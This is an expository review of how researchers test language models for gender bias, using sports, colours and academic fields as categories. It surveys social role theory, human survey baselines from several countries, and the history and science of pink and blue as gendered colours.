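# Gender bias in language models tested with sports, colours and academic fields

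## Social roles, stereotypes and the reason for testing these three domains

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting likely next words. Researchers look for gender bias in language models partly by having them generate fictional characters. In *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs*, Kalhor and Bahrak (2025) told four models that the user was writing a story about a character who likes the color green, and asked for a name. They repeated the request a hundred times with each model and recorded whether each name was a woman's or a man's.

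That request has nothing to do with gender. If 80 of the hundred names belong to women, the female share for green is 80%. That figure means little alone, because a model may favor women's names whatever the color. It matters more how much the female share changes when the tester replaces green with pink or black. An association is a measurable tendency to link a category, such as a color, with one gender. Testers look for associations with sports and academic fields in the same way. Most earlier tests used occupations. The argument for testing other categories starts with where gender stereotypes come from.

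### Observed roles and inferred natures

A stereotype is a widely shared belief about what members of a group are like or should be like. The psychologist Alice Eagly developed social role theory, an influential explanation of what gender stereotypes contain. According to Wood and Eagly (2012), in *Biosocial Construction of Sex Differences and Similarities in Behavior*, every society divides work between women and men in a way that depends on childbearing, men's greater size and strength, and the local economy. People see mostly women looking after children and conclude that women are caring, or see mostly men fighting wars and conclude that men are tough. Psychologists call this inference from behavior to character correspondent inference. These beliefs then influence behavior, because parents and peers encourage what seems to fit and people hold themselves to the same standard. As a result,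 the division of work comes to look like a product of women's and men's natures.

In the first experiments, published in 1984 as *Gender Stereotypes Stem from the Distribution of Women and Men into Social Roles*, Eagly and Steffen had participants read a description of a man or a woman and rate that person's attributes. Having a job then made a person seem more assertive and less warm. Wood and Eagly note that it no longer has this effect in the United States, now that paid work is ordinary for women, roughly as the theory predicts. Koenig and Eagly, in *Evidence for the Social Role Theory of Stereotype Content* (2014), looked beyond gender. They asked people which occupations various social groups typically hold, and found that the traits people ascribe to those occupations closely matched the groups' stereotypes. When they described a future in which a group held different jobs, participants'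 predictions about the group's character matched the new jobs more than the current stereotype.

Surveys across countries support the same conclusion. Northwestern University's *Gender stereotypes reflect the division of labor between women and men* (2026) describes a comparison of surveys from 22 nations in 1995 and 40 nations in 2023. Respondents everywhere saw men as more ambitious and competitive and women as warmer. The belief in women's warmth was stronger where women were more concentrated in jobs such as teaching. This correlation doesn't show whether the beliefs or the division of jobs came first, since the theory holds that each shapes the other.

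Critics of social role theory object that women's roles have changed enormously while gender stereotypes have barely changed. Koenig and Eagly answer that the theory never implied that every change in roles would change a stereotype. Wood and Eagly add that women's most common jobs in the United States are still in secretarial work, nursing, teaching and sales, and that beliefs about women's intelligence did change. The reply is fair, but it makes the theory harder to refute.

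Stereotypes can also be descriptive, meaning beliefs about what women or men typically do, or prescriptive, meaning beliefs about what they ought or ought not to do. The distinction affects what a tester can conclude. Koenig (2018), in *Comparing Prescriptive and Descriptive Gender Stereotypes About Children, Adults, and the Elderly*, explains that people who break a descriptive stereotype cause surprise, while those who break a prescriptive one provoke anger and may be disliked or lose a job offer.

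Beliefs about what is typical of each sex often match beliefs about what is desirable, because people tend to approve of what they consider typical, but the two can differ. Koenig cites an earlier study in which adults thought that boys and girls aged four to seven differed on 24 of 25 traits, but considered only 16 of the 25 more desirable in one sex than the other. In Koenig's own three American samples, participants thought that society wants men to look masculine, to avoid looking feminine and to take an interest in science and technology. The prescriptions for toddlers mostly concerned appearance and play. Prescriptions also vary with culture. *Does Culture Moderate Gender Stereotypes?* (2024), which covers 62 nations, found that people in more collectivistic nations prescribed relatively more warmth and helpfulness to men.

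A list of names cannot show which kind of stereotype produced it. A model that always makes the gymnast a woman may be reflecting text about who does gymnastics or text about who should do it.

### How a model comes to share the association

Wood and Eagly describe how communities express gender beliefs in songs, legends, novels and films, from which children learn them. In one field experiment they cite, children who used a gender-stereotyped school reader were less likely to think that activities suit both boys and girls than children who used a neutral one.

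A language model learns from text alone. During training, its internal numbers are adjusted so that it assigns more probability to the word that actually comes next. If "she" follows "the nurse" more often than "he" does, the adjustments push the model toward "she", even if no text states that nurses are women. The effect is visible in a base model, which has had only this first training. In *Exposing the Unsaid* (2026), researchers gave a base model a sentence about someone who has just received a degree and wants to become something. After names such as Lisa and Mary, the likely continuations included "nurse" and "teacher". After names such as Robert and Charles, one likely continuation contained "professional" and then "soccer player".

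However, text is a poor guide to how many women and men work in each occupation. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) searched one model's training text for 220 occupations and found only 28 that appeared more often with female words than with male ones. Women were slightly rarer in the text the base model generated than in its training text.

Most people use models that have been trained further on example answers and on judgments of which answers are better. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had successive versions of one model write about workers of unstated gender. Each stage of this further training raised the odds that the worker was a woman, to about three times the base model's odds by the end, but the order of the occupations stayed the same. Compared with an artist, a secretary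 had about eight times the odds of being a woman, and a carpenter had less than a hundredth of the odds. A tester therefore has to distinguish the overall lean, which is a model's tendency to answer with one gender whatever the category, from the category effect, which is how much the female share changes from one category to another.

### Why occupations are not enough

Sabir and Sharma (2025) observe in *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles* that the main benchmarks for gender bias are based on occupations. The best known, WinoBias, contains 3,160 sentences, such as one in which a physician hires a secretary because "he" or "she" was overwhelmed with clients. It tests whether a model identifies the right person as readily when the pronoun goes against the stereotype. Researchers still use it, for instance in *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026).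 Occupations were a natural starting point. Koenig and Eagly chose them for their own studies because jobs seldom represent social groups equally and governments publish detailed figures on who holds them.

One drawback of existing occupation tests is that models may have already seen them. Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, avoided WinoBias because its sentences are in a public online repository and have probably entered the training data of current models. A model that has seen the test may do well on it without being any less biased elsewhere, and *Assessing Gender Bias in LLMs* (2024) warns that such overlap can hide the true extent of bias. However, Kotek and colleagues report that GPT-4, which had very likely seen WinoBias, still got 26% of the anti-stereotypical questions wrong, against 8% of the stereotypical ones. Contamination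 is a reason to distrust a good score on an old benchmark, but only a weak reason to stop testing occupations, because testers can write new sentences about doctors and nurses, as Kotek and colleagues did.

Labor statistics complicate tests of occupational bias, because a model that makes every plumber a man can be defended on the grounds that most plumbers are men. Kotek and colleagues tried to separate fact from belief by comparing models' choices with official job figures and with people's ratings of how male or female each occupation seems. They used Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree and equals 1 when the order is identical. For sentences with "he", the agreement was 0.67 with the ratings and 0.50 with the job figures. For "she", the two values were nearly the same, at 0.49 and 0.46. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten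 models for stories about people in 106 occupations and found a more consistent pattern, with every model's ranking closer to the human ratings than to the labor data.

Koenig and Eagly cite a study in which people's estimates of the sex make-up of occupations correlated at 0.93 with the real figures. When belief and fact are this close, a test can reveal little about which of them a model follows. Kotek and colleagues would not accept the defense that a model is only reflecting the real figures, because the low number of women in some professions results from barriers that once kept them out, and a model that repeats the number helps to prolong it.

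Tests based on occupations also miss gender associations that have nothing to do with a job title. Sabir and Sharma tested an older model, GPT-2 XL, on a sentence in which a chef mentions who crafted a recipe, and it favored "her" over "him" by 53% to 47%. When they replaced "the chef" with "someone", the margin grew to 65% to 35%. The word "chef" had made "him" more likely, partly offsetting the association between the rest of the sentence and women.

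### What sport, color and academic fields add

Testers can make mistakes when they rely on their own sense of what counts as a stereotype. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, asked 80 Americans which everyday objects they associate with women or with men. Earlier researchers had treated the computer keyboard as a male stereotype, but none of the participants asked about it linked it with either gender. A domain is worth testing only if there is evidence that people hold gendered beliefs about it, and such evidence exists for sports, colours and academic fields.

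Of the three domains, sport is the closest to occupations. Women and men take part in different sports in different numbers, so the statistical defense can be made here too. Wood and Eagly trace the division of labor partly to men's size and strength. Most paid work now depends little on either, but many sports still reward both. Koenig found that men are expected to look masculine and avoid looking feminine, which suggests why people might have different expectations of a boxer and a figure skater even if they have no idea how many women do either sport. Most sports also hold separate competitions for women and men. Writers often label only the women's event by gender, and a model trained on their reports can learn to do the same.

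Some sports are more strongly linked with one gender than others, which helps a tester see whether a model is simply repeating what people believe. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 15 of the 21 people asked about a baseball bat linked it with men. Of the 14 asked about a tennis racket, three linked it with women and two with men. A model that gives tennis and baseball the same gender association is therefore not just repeating people's beliefs.

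Social role theory has little direct application to color, because a preference for green is not a role in which anyone can observe women or men. It applies only through customs of dress and play, as when the parents in one study cited by Koenig complained that their daughters were too taken with pink and princesses. Liking a color takes no strength or qualification and is not a job, so if a model always gives the lover of pink a woman's name, ability and the labor market cannot justify the pattern. The link is almost entirely convention, apart from any real differences in taste that the convention has produced. When the answer is a name, a model may also choose it because it matches a color word, since English has many women's names that are also color words, such as Violet and Olive.

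Official figures exist for academic fields, but they differ between countries. According to UNESCO data cited by Kalhor and Bahrak, women make up about 70% of engineering and STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) graduates in Iran. If a model answers a Persian request about an engineering student with a man's name, it does not reflect Iranian universities, but a tester who relies on American job statistics would not notice this. Beliefs can also be compared across countries. Napp (2023) used text from more than 70 countries to measure how strongly each links men with mathematics or science and women with the arts.

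Gender bias about academic fields also matters more than bias about colors. Kotek and colleagues cite developmental research showing that children absorb what society expects of them and may change their interests and academic paths to match. Koenig found that people think men should be interested in science, not only that they are. However, academic fields overlap with occupations, since engineering students become engineers, so a skew in one is not fully independent evidence of a skew in the other.

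### Limits of the choice

Kalhor and Bahrak used ten sports, ten colors and 66 academic fields in ten groups. Ten items are too few to represent a domain. Replacing one sport can change the average female share by up to ten percentage points, and a list with many sports like wrestling and boxing will make sport look more male than one that includes volleyball and riding. Asking each question a hundred times makes the estimate for each sport more precise, but it doesn't make the list more representative. The choice of items can also bias a longer list. Gadhia and colleagues chose their 15 occupations partly from a preliminary trial of the model, and they acknowledge that this may have favored jobs the model assigns to women too often. Claims about particular categories are therefore safer than claims that one domain is more biased than another.

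Nearly all of these studies also treat gender as two categories. Gadhia and colleagues did so because American labor statistics do, and Kalhor and Bahrak because the tools that guess gender from names return only "male" or "female". Both groups acknowledge that gender is not binary. The simplification can distort results even for someone interested only in women and men. A character called Alex gets a gender label that the model's text may never have implied, and a story that uses "they" throughout may not be counted. Chen and colleagues left out names that their software could not classify as male or female, while Thaler and colleagues discarded every text with no gendered words or with both male and female ones. The female share is then calculated only from answers that fit the two categories, so a model that often avoids gender can look just as skewed as one that never does.

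## What people believe about women's and men's sports

To judge whether a model's answers about sports repeat a stereotype, a tester needs to compare them with what people believe. Surveys can supply this baseline, and researchers have run them since the 1960s. The surveys usually let people answer that a sport is equally for women and men, and for many sports this is the most common answer. A model asked for a character's name does not have that option.

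### Metheny's classification

Much of this research goes back to Eleanor Metheny, an American philosopher of sport. In 1965 she used data from college women to work out which sports American society considered acceptable for women. *Rachael Eleanor Metheny*, a paper about her work, describes the book containing this classification as one of the first feminist critiques of modern sport. The classification therefore records a social rule that she was criticizing.

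Barnaba (1983), in *Attitudes toward the femininity and acceptability of female sport participation*, gives Metheny's full criteria for judging women's sports. A sport was unacceptable if it involved overcoming an opponent through bodily contact, applying force directly to a heavy object, or moving the body over a long distance or for a long time. Metheny also ruled out face-to-face contests in which some contact might occur. These criteria excluded boxing, judo, weightlifting, the hammer throw and every team game except volleyball.

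In the sports Metheny classed as wholly acceptable, the athlete does at least one of four things: moves in aesthetically pleasing patterns (figure skating), strikes a light object with a light implement (golf), uses a device to move faster (skiing), or faces an opponent across a barrier such as a net (tennis). Metheny placed sports such as the javelin, the long jump and gymnastics between the two classes, as possibly appropriate, because they call for moderate force or a visible display of strength.

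These are prescriptive beliefs about what women ought to do. Metheny treated "acceptable" and "feminine" as nearly the same thing, and Barnaba tested whether students did too. She showed 120 undergraduates 18 slides of a woman performing softball skills. Half were asked to choose the more feminine movements and half the more acceptable ones. The women's choices differed significantly between the two wordings, but the men's did not. Barnaba concluded that students accepted movements that are unfeminine under Metheny's theory. The experiment covered only one sport at one college, so it is a narrow test of the whole classification, but it shows that a survey's wording can change its result.

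Prohibitions on women playing certain sports seem to have weakened. In *Social acceptability of sport for young women*, Germone and Furst (1991) asked 111 college-age men and women which sports they would forbid a daughter to play. The respondents would have allowed nearly all sports, including contact sports. But people continued to describe sports as masculine or feminine.

### Ways of measuring the belief

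Researchers most often measure beliefs about women's and men's sports with a rating scale that runs from "very feminine" to "very masculine". Valtorta, Morini and Monaci (2024), in *Development and validation of the Gender Stereotypes in Sport Scale (GSSS)*, report that studies using it in France, Sweden, the United States and China found similar results. In France, people rated combat sports, contact team sports and motor sports as mainly masculine, and synchronized swimming and dancing as feminine. Valtorta and colleagues point out that the scale measures only how feminine or masculine people consider an activity. It does not measure whether they think women play it badly or deserve less pay for it.

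*Sport Stereotypes and Gender* (Csizma, Wittig and Schurr, 1988) is one of the widest surveys, covering 68 sports. One group judged how masculine or feminine each sport was. A separate group rated how acceptable it was for women and for men to play each sport, and how likely they were to play it. The two groups' judgments were closely correlated, especially for ratings of women's participation.

Two other designs look more like the tests that researchers now give to language models. In *Gender Typing of Sports*, Riemer and Visio (2003) named a sport to American schoolchildren from kindergarten to sixth grade and asked whether a boy called David would play it, a girl called Jane would, or both would. Older pupils used a five-point scale. The pupils linked some sports, such as aerobics and American football, with one gender, but according to Schmalz and Kerstetter (2006), in *Girlie Girls and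 Manly Men*, more sports came out as neutral than in Metheny's classification. The children could answer "both", whereas a model that has to give one name must choose David or Jane even for a sport it links with neither.

The question "would David play it?" is also ambiguous, since a child may think about who usually plays or about who should. Schmalz and Kerstetter explain that "who usually" questions measure whether children know a stereotype, while "who should" questions measure whether they agree with it. They used "should" in their survey of 444 children aged eight to ten, and concluded that girls have more freedom than boys to play sports associated with the other gender. In a baseline built from such answers, people may therefore be more willing to imagine a girl playing soccer than a boy doing rhythmic gymnastics.

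In the other design, a psychologist told people only that a fictitious person enjoyed a certain masculine or feminine sport, and recorded what they concluded about that person. Participants who had described their own personalities in terms conventional for their sex were more likely than others to draw conclusions that matched the gender of the sport. A human baseline therefore averages over people who stereotype to different degrees, and it depends on who takes part. Valtorta and colleagues cite a Swedish study by Nathalie Koivula that found a similar pattern. Men, and people who had internalized the male stereotype more strongly, were more inclined to classify sports as masculine or feminine.

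### Differences between countries

Marelić, Đurković and Antekolović (2025), in *Gender Typing of Sports in Croatia*, asked 268 students at a sports faculty to classify 19 sports as male, female or equally male and female. Most students classified rugby, Formula racing, boxing, water polo and soccer as male, and rhythmic gymnastics, aerobics and synchronized swimming as female. A majority classified each of the other eleven as equally male and female.

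Melo, Silva and colleagues (2018), in *Cultura de gênero (CG) dos esportes no Brasil*, asked 441 physical education students in Brasília to rate 46 sports on a five-point scale. The students classified 30 sports as neutral, 12 as masculine and three as feminine, and split evenly between neutral and masculine on rowing. The students in both surveys were training for work in sport, so the surveys are easier to compare with each other but less representative of the public.

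The table shows the most common answer for each sport that appears in both surveys. The Brazilian percentages count "very masculine" answers as "masculine" and "very feminine" answers as "feminine".

| Sport | Croatia | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing | male, 87% | masculine, 91% |
| Soccer | male, 60% | masculine, 69% |
| Water polo | male, 85% | neutral, 58% |
| Sailing | neutral, 65% | masculine, 66% |
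| Basketball | neutral, 53% | neutral, 85% |
| Volleyball | neutral, 66% | neutral, 92% |
| Tennis | neutral, 90% | neutral, 80% |
| Swimming | neutral, 91% | neutral, 98% |
| Artistic gymnastics | neutral, 68% | feminine, 65% |
| Synchronized swimming | female, 75% | feminine, 80% |
| Rhythmic gymnastics | female, 93% | feminine, 81% |

The students agree about boxing and rhythmic gymnastics but not about water polo, sailing or artistic gymnastics. A tester who used Croatian beliefs to judge a model's answers in Portuguese would misjudge its answers about the last three sports.

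Sports classed as neutral differ in how many people link them with one gender. Almost no Brazilian student linked swimming with either gender. Basketball is also classed as neutral in Croatia, but of the students who had never played it, 46% called it male and 1% female. Of those who had never played volleyball, 32% called it female and 3% male. A model that usually made the basketball player a man and the volleyball player a woman would match most of the students who gave these sports a gender, even though both sports are classed as neutral.

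The number of neutral sports also depends on how answers are counted. Melo and colleagues classified each sport by its most common answer. Skating therefore counts as neutral because 42% of students chose "neutral", although 56% chose either "feminine" (41%) or "very feminine" (15%). Taekwondo is neutral by the same rule, although 54% called it masculine or very masculine. With only three possible answers, as in Croatia, skating would probably have counted as feminine and taekwondo as masculine. Differences in method may also help explain why other surveys find so few neutral sports. Marelić and colleagues cite research by Marie Hardin and Jennifer Greer in which 340 students rated most sports as masculine, including newer action sports.

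In *Social representation of masculine and feminine sports among Saudi adolescents*, Alsamih (2024) asked 280 Saudis aged 12 to 17 to name three masculine sports, three feminine sports and three sports for both genders, without giving them a list to choose from. About 65% named soccer as masculine, 42% as a sport for both and 20% as feminine. Swimming also appeared in all three categories. Alsamih suggests that the overlap may reflect the country's recent efforts to bring women into sport, though a single survey cannot show a change over time.

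Answers of this kind partly measure how readily a sport comes to mind. Only 56 of the adolescents (20%) named boxing as masculine, while 183 named soccer. But only one named boxing as feminine, while 56 named soccer as feminine. Boxing therefore has the more one-sided association, even though more adolescents thought of soccer.

### Why people link a sport with one gender

Metheny's criteria imply that a sport's physical demands determine how masculine or feminine people consider it. Csizma, Wittig and Schurr found that their own results agreed with the criteria most consistently for sports rated extremely masculine or extremely feminine. Physical demands explain less about how people see the sports in between.

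The Brazilian results include exceptions to Metheny's criteria in both directions. Most students called judo, handball and basketball each neutral, although all three involve the kind of contact that the criteria exclude. Most called skateboarding, surfing and sailing masculine, although these involve no contact and the athlete uses a device to move faster, as in skiing. Archery and shooting are both target sports, but 63% considered archery neutral and 62% considered shooting masculine. Danger may explain some of these cases. Melo and colleagues found that men rated car racing and parachuting as more masculine than women did, while women rated throwing events and martial arts as more masculine than men did.

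Softball offers a better test, because its physical demands have changed little while opinions of it have changed a lot. Barnaba reviews a 1969 survey in which respondents ranked softball players as the least feminine of the athletes they considered. In a 1973 survey, residents of Toledo, Ohio, put softball among the sports most damaging to a woman's feminine image. Marelić and colleagues cite American research from 2022 that lists it among the most feminine sports, along with gymnastics, volleyball and tennis. The most likely reason is that Americans now mostly see women and girls playing it. However, part of the apparent reversal may be due to the earlier questions being prescriptive and the later one descriptive, since people can regard softball as a women's sport and still consider its players unfeminine.

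Csizma, Wittig and Schurr also concluded that beliefs depend on who actually plays. Their evidence is that people rated women as less likely to take part in the more masculine sports. But those ratings are also beliefs. Someone who thinks of boxing as masculine may infer that few women box, without ever having seen who does.

Marelić and colleagues tested the effect of experience more directly, by comparing students who had played each sport with those who had not. Experience made almost no difference for soccer, which 60.5% of players and 59.3% of the others called a male sport. The only significant difference was for skiing, which just five students had practiced. The researchers infer that social norms matter more than personal knowledge. This inference goes somewhat too far, since all the students knew a good deal about sport and a man who has played soccer has probably played mostly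 with other men. Their comparison of men and women is more persuasive. Of the 19 sports, men assigned an average of 10.2 to a single gender, and women 8.3. The men and women attended the same faculty and had similar information about who competes, so something else must have influenced their answers.

The influence of media coverage is harder to assess because most of the evidence concerns what the media show, not what audiences conclude from it. Melo and colleagues suggest that Brazilians see sailing and shooting as masculine because they know these sports only from the media, where the Brazilian stars are men, but they did not measure what the students had watched. Students in Croatia considered sailing neutral even though only one of the 268 had ever practiced it, so a lack of first-hand experience cannot by itself explain the Brazilian result. Advertising has a similar imbalance. *Gender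 typing of children's sports toys persists* (2024) reports an analysis of 107 toy listings on retail websites that found twice as many boys as girls in the photographs. The boys were also more often actively playing.

Surveys cannot fully separate the three explanations, partly because beliefs about bodies once determined who could play. Marelić and colleagues recount that organizers long steered women toward graceful or non-contact sports. Volleyball, in which a net separates the teams, became the first women's team sport at the Olympics in 1964. The rules also kept men out of rhythmic gymnastics and synchronized swimming for many years. People who now link those sports with women may be responding to the movements, to the athletes they have seen or to broadcasts of both, all of which go back to the same rules.

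### Participation as a baseline

Beliefs about who plays sports can be compared with actual participation, but participation figures depend heavily on what researchers count. Grand Valley State University's *Males play sports much more than females* (2012) summarizes three American studies. In the first, 112,000 adults described their activities on one day. Women accounted for 51% of the occasions of non-competitive exercise but only 24% of those of sport. Observers at 41 public parks found a wider gap between men and women, with women making up 37% of those exercising and 12% of those playing sports. At 34 colleges and universities, women accounted for 26% of roughly 200,000 registrations for intramural sports, in which students compete against others from the same institution.

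In Italy, women make up 43.3% of people who practice a sport, according to figures cited by Valtorta and colleagues. That is almost twice women's share in the American time-use figures, but the two are not directly comparable. The Italian figure counts people, while the American one counts occasions, so a man who plays five times a week has more weight in the American one. The American figures are also more than a decade older.

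These totals are relevant when a prompt mentions an athlete without naming a sport, since a model may then assume the athlete is a man. They cannot serve as a baseline for individual sports, because a country where women are 43% of those who practice sport may still have few female boxers and few male rhythmic gymnasts. To test a particular sport, a tester needs counts of the women and men who practice it in that country, and has to decide whether to include everyone who trains or only registered competitors.

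The belief surveys cannot replace such counts. In Croatia, 94% of the students called rugby a male sport. That figure measures how many students share the belief, not how many rugby players are men, so a model that made 94 out of 100 rugby players men would not necessarily match either the students' beliefs or the membership of Croatian rugby clubs.

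## How colours came to be linked with gender

A tester can in principle count the women and men who play a sport. For colours, the nearest equivalent is a survey of which ones women and men prefer. But someone who calls pink a girls' colour may mean that girls like it, that people think of it as feminine, or that adults buy it for girls, and each claim requires separate evidence.

The colours people wear, the colours they prefer and the colours they associate with a gender can differ widely. Cohen (2012), in *Children's Gender and Parents' Color Preferences*, cites observations from two American preschools, where 61% of girls wore something pink each day and no boy ever did. In Cohen's own survey of American parents, only 6.6% of mothers and 0.5% of fathers named pink as their favourite colour. People consider blue masculine, according to research cited in *English colour terms carry gender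 and valence biases*, yet it is also one of young women's most common favourites.

If a model gives a woman's name to a character described only as liking pink, it may be drawing on text about femininity or baby clothes.

### Pink and blue in American children's clothing

Most of what is known about the American custom comes from the dress historian Jo Paoletti. Smithsonian magazine's *Unraveling the Colorful History of Why Girls Wear Pink* summarizes her account. In the 19th century, babies of both sexes wore white dresses, which parents could bleach, and boys wore dresses until about age six or seven. Pastels became popular for babies in the middle of the century, but without a fixed meaning. Some advisers recommended blue for blue-eyed babies and pink for brown-eyed ones. In 1927 *Time* printed a chart of department stores' advice, in which four stores recommended pink for boys and four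 recommended it for girls.

The best-known evidence is a passage from a 1918 trade magazine, which called pink for boys "the generally accepted rule" because pink was the stronger colour. Writers often leave out the start of the passage, quoted in Live Science's *Why Is Pink for Girls and Blue for Boys?*, where the magazine acknowledged "a great diversity of opinion".

In Paoletti's account, the modern convention of pink for girls and blue for boys began to dominate after the Second World War, weakened in the 1970s and settled only in the 1980s. For two years in the 1970s, the retailer Sears showed no pink clothing for toddlers in its catalog. Pink returned partly because prenatal testing let parents shop for a girl or a boy before the birth. Paoletti suggests that this convention won because France, where pink was already for girls, set the fashion.

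Other writers simplified this history into a story in which pink was once the boys' colour and the two colours then swapped. Cohen, for example, writes that today's assignment "was reversed a century ago". The psychologist Marco Del Giudice called this story a scientific urban legend in 2012. He and Paoletti agree that she herself had claimed only that the custom was inconsistent.

In a second article, *Pink, Blue, and Gender*, Del Giudice (2017) searched Google's database of English-language books for phrases such as "pink for girls" and "blue for girls". The modern convention of pink for girls and blue for boys was overwhelmingly more common throughout 1881 to 2000. American newspapers and magazines from 1881 to 1930 were more evenly split, with 34 statements of the modern convention and 28 of the opposite one. Counting the quotations he reprints by date gives 25 statements of the modern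 convention and 26 of the opposite one up to 1920. From 1921 to 1930 the modern convention leads by 9 to 2, although 11 statements are very few.

Neither source is a good record of what babies wore. Del Giudice himself thinks that the opposite rule may have appeared in too few books for the database to include it. Paoletti objects, in the co-written *I've Got Those Evidentiary Blues (and Pinks)*, that books often ignore everyday practice. She prefers evidence such as baby albums, which show that in the 1930s newborns of both sexes received both pink and blue clothes. The newspapers probably exaggerate how much doubt there was, because many of the quotations come from advice columns answering readers who did not know the rule. In 1919 one columnist gave the modern rule and added that many mothers who liked pink used it for boys as well.

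The printed record therefore supports Paoletti's original claim better than it supports the story of a reversal. The American press printed two competing rules until about 1920, and the modern one then became the more common one.

### The case for an evolved preference

A period of inconsistency is weaker evidence against an inborn preference for pink or blue than a complete reversal would have been. Del Giudice argues that a slight inborn preference might take a long time to influence custom, particularly when mothers chose their children's clothes and dyers could not yet produce today's bright pinks. This is possible, but almost any history short of a reversal would fit the argument, so the history is a poor test of it.

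Anya Hurlbert and Yazhu Ling published the best-known biological proposal in 2007. *Cultural Components of Sex Differences in Color Preference* (Davis, Robertson and colleagues, 2021) describes their experiment, in which British and Chinese adults living in a British city saw pairs of coloured rectangles and picked the one they preferred. Hurlbert and Ling then related these choices to how human vision processes colour. The eye has three types of cone cell, which respond best to long, medium or short wavelengths. The visual system compares the long and medium signals to place a colour on a scale from reddish to greenish. It compares the short signal with the other two combined to place the colour on a scale from bluish to yellowish. Women tended to prefer colours toward the reddish end of the first scale, while men leaned toward blue-green, though less strongly.

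Hurlbert and Ling suggested two evolutionary reasons. If women did most of the gathering, they would have gained more from spotting red fruit among green leaves. They may also have gained more from noticing emotions that flush the skin. Del Giudice considers both ideas speculative but not far-fetched, since there is evidence that finding fruit and reading social signals both influenced the evolution of colour vision in primates. He adds that redness in the skin is a sign of health, and that the pink skin of babies might help explain why women would like the colour. He also finds it remarkable that most of the cross-cultural studies show a similar difference between the sexes despite their small samples.

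Davis and colleagues list evidence against a biological explanation. Gorillas and chimpanzees show no sex difference in their preferences among blue, green and red. If reddish colours signalled a healthy mate, women should like them more than girls do, but several studies have found the opposite. Infants aged three months to two years show no sex difference, and the difference emerges at about the age when children start to learn which gender they are. In *Pretty in pink*, LoBue and DeLoache (2011) offered young children pairs of objects, one of which was always pink. By the age of two, girls chose pink more often than boys did, while boys increasingly avoided it. Late emergence is what one would expect if children learn the preference, but it does not rule out biology, because hormones can affect behaviour years after birth.

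In *An experimental study of gender and cultural differences in hue preference*, Al-Rasheed (2015) repeated the design with students in Saudi Arabia and England. Men in both countries liked blue-green most. Saudi women preferred reddish pinks, while English women's preferences peaked between purple and blue-green. The sexes differed in both countries but not in the same way, and Al-Rasheed concluded that the results did not support a universal sex difference.

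### Red in Papua and pink in Brisbane

Students in Riyadh and Surrey see many of the same films, advertisements and websites, so a shared pattern could still come from shared culture. Sorokowski, Sorokowska and Witzel (2014), in *Sex differences in color preferences transcend extreme differences in culture and ecology*, looked for a group with much less exposure to such media. They compared 200 residents of the Polish city of Wrocław with 108 Yali, who live in remote mountain villages in Indonesian Papua without electricity or television. Each adult looked at a printed wheel of 12 colours and pointed to a favourite.

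Overall, Poles chose blue most often, while the Yali chose red and yellow. For each colour, the researchers then subtracted the percentage of men who chose it from the percentage of women who did. These 12 differences correlated at r = .93 between Poland and Papua, where 1 would be a perfect match. In both places, women chose red more often than men did, and men chose blue more often than women did. The correlation doesn't measure how well sex predicts an individual's choice. It would also be high if the differences were large in one place and small in the other, as long as they followed the same pattern.

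Sorokowski and colleagues doubt that the biology of colour vision explains the pattern. Hurlbert and Ling's reddish–greenish scale accounted for 41% of the variation in the sex differences, while a simple measure of how close each colour is to red or blue accounted for 72%. They suggest that the colours of the natural environment, or social uses of colour, could produce similar experiences in very different cultures.

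Davis and colleagues tested whether children aged 4 to 11 preferred pink. They visited Shipibo villages in the Peruvian Amazon, villages on the island of Tanna in Vanuatu that keep to traditional custom, and BaYaka foragers in the Republic of Congo. For comparison, they tested children at a museum in Brisbane, Australia. The abstract reports 232 children, but the paper's table of participants lists 250. Each child chose between two colours five times and scored a point for every pink or red choice. Random choices would give an average score of 2.5.

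In Brisbane, girls averaged 2.84 and boys 1.14. These averages were 1.24 standard deviations apart (d = 1.24), a large difference. In the three small-scale societies, d ranged from −0.31 to 0.23, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The samples were too small to rule out a modest difference, but the results make one as large as Brisbane's unlikely. The Tanna villages had clearly separate roles for men and women, so strong gender roles alone do not lead girls to prefer pink.

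Nearly all of the Brisbane gap came from boys avoiding pink. The girls' average was not significantly above chance. The gap appeared when children chose between pink and a darker blue, but not between red and that same blue, or between pink and an equally pale blue. Davis and colleagues conclude that pink itself, rather than reddish colours in general, marks gender. The pale blue result does not fit this conclusion well, but that result rests on a single choice by each child.

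The findings from Papua and Brisbane are compatible, because the wheel of 12 colours shown to the Yali contained no pink. A Yali woman's choice of red therefore doesn't show whether she would like pink. The tasks also differed, and a child who picks blue over pink may have another favourite colour.

Age may matter as well. Jonauskaite, Dael and colleagues (2019), in *Pink for Girls, Red for Boys, and Blue for Both Genders*, asked Swiss participants to pick their favourite from all the colours a computer screen can show. Among children aged 10 to 14, 23.5% of boys and 6.6% of girls chose red, but among adults, women were more likely than men to choose it. Findings from children cannot refute findings from adults if the sex difference for red can change direction between childhood and adulthood within one country.

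The evidence that children learn the link between girls and pink is fairly strong. The difference between men's and women's preferences for red and blue is harder to explain, and it may not be universal. Studies of Himba adults in Namibia and Hadza adults in Tanzania found no female preference for pink. Sorokowski and colleagues suggest that the Himba study may have missed a difference because it showed the colours on a computer screen, where the unfamiliar glow could have drawn everyone to the brightest ones.

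### Color as a cue to gender

People can also treat a colour as a sign of gender regardless of which colours they like. Cunningham and Macrae argued in *The colour of gender stereotyping* (2011) that pink and blue automatically bring gender stereotypes to mind. Psychologists often test for automatic associations with a Stroop task, in which people respond to one feature of an item while trying to ignore another. In the classic version, people take longer to name the ink colour of a word when the word names a different colour. *An ERP Study of the Temporal Course of Gender–Color Stroop Effect* applies the idea to gender and uses brain recordings to track the timing of the response. Its introduction describes colour as a quick, low-effort way to judge someone's gender.

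The association forms early. Al-Rasheed cites an experiment in which two-year-olds heard a voice and then saw pink and blue. They looked at pink for longer after a man's voice than after a woman's, which suggests that the combination surprised them. Children can also pick up new associations easily. In *Pretty in pink and boisterous in blue?* (2018), Sui Ping Yeung and Wang Ivy Wong tested how gender labels on neutral colours affected 129 children aged five to seven in Hong Kong. They found that the children's ideas of what suits their gender were easy to change. The children also showed the familiar preferences for pink and blue, so these preferences are not confined to the West.

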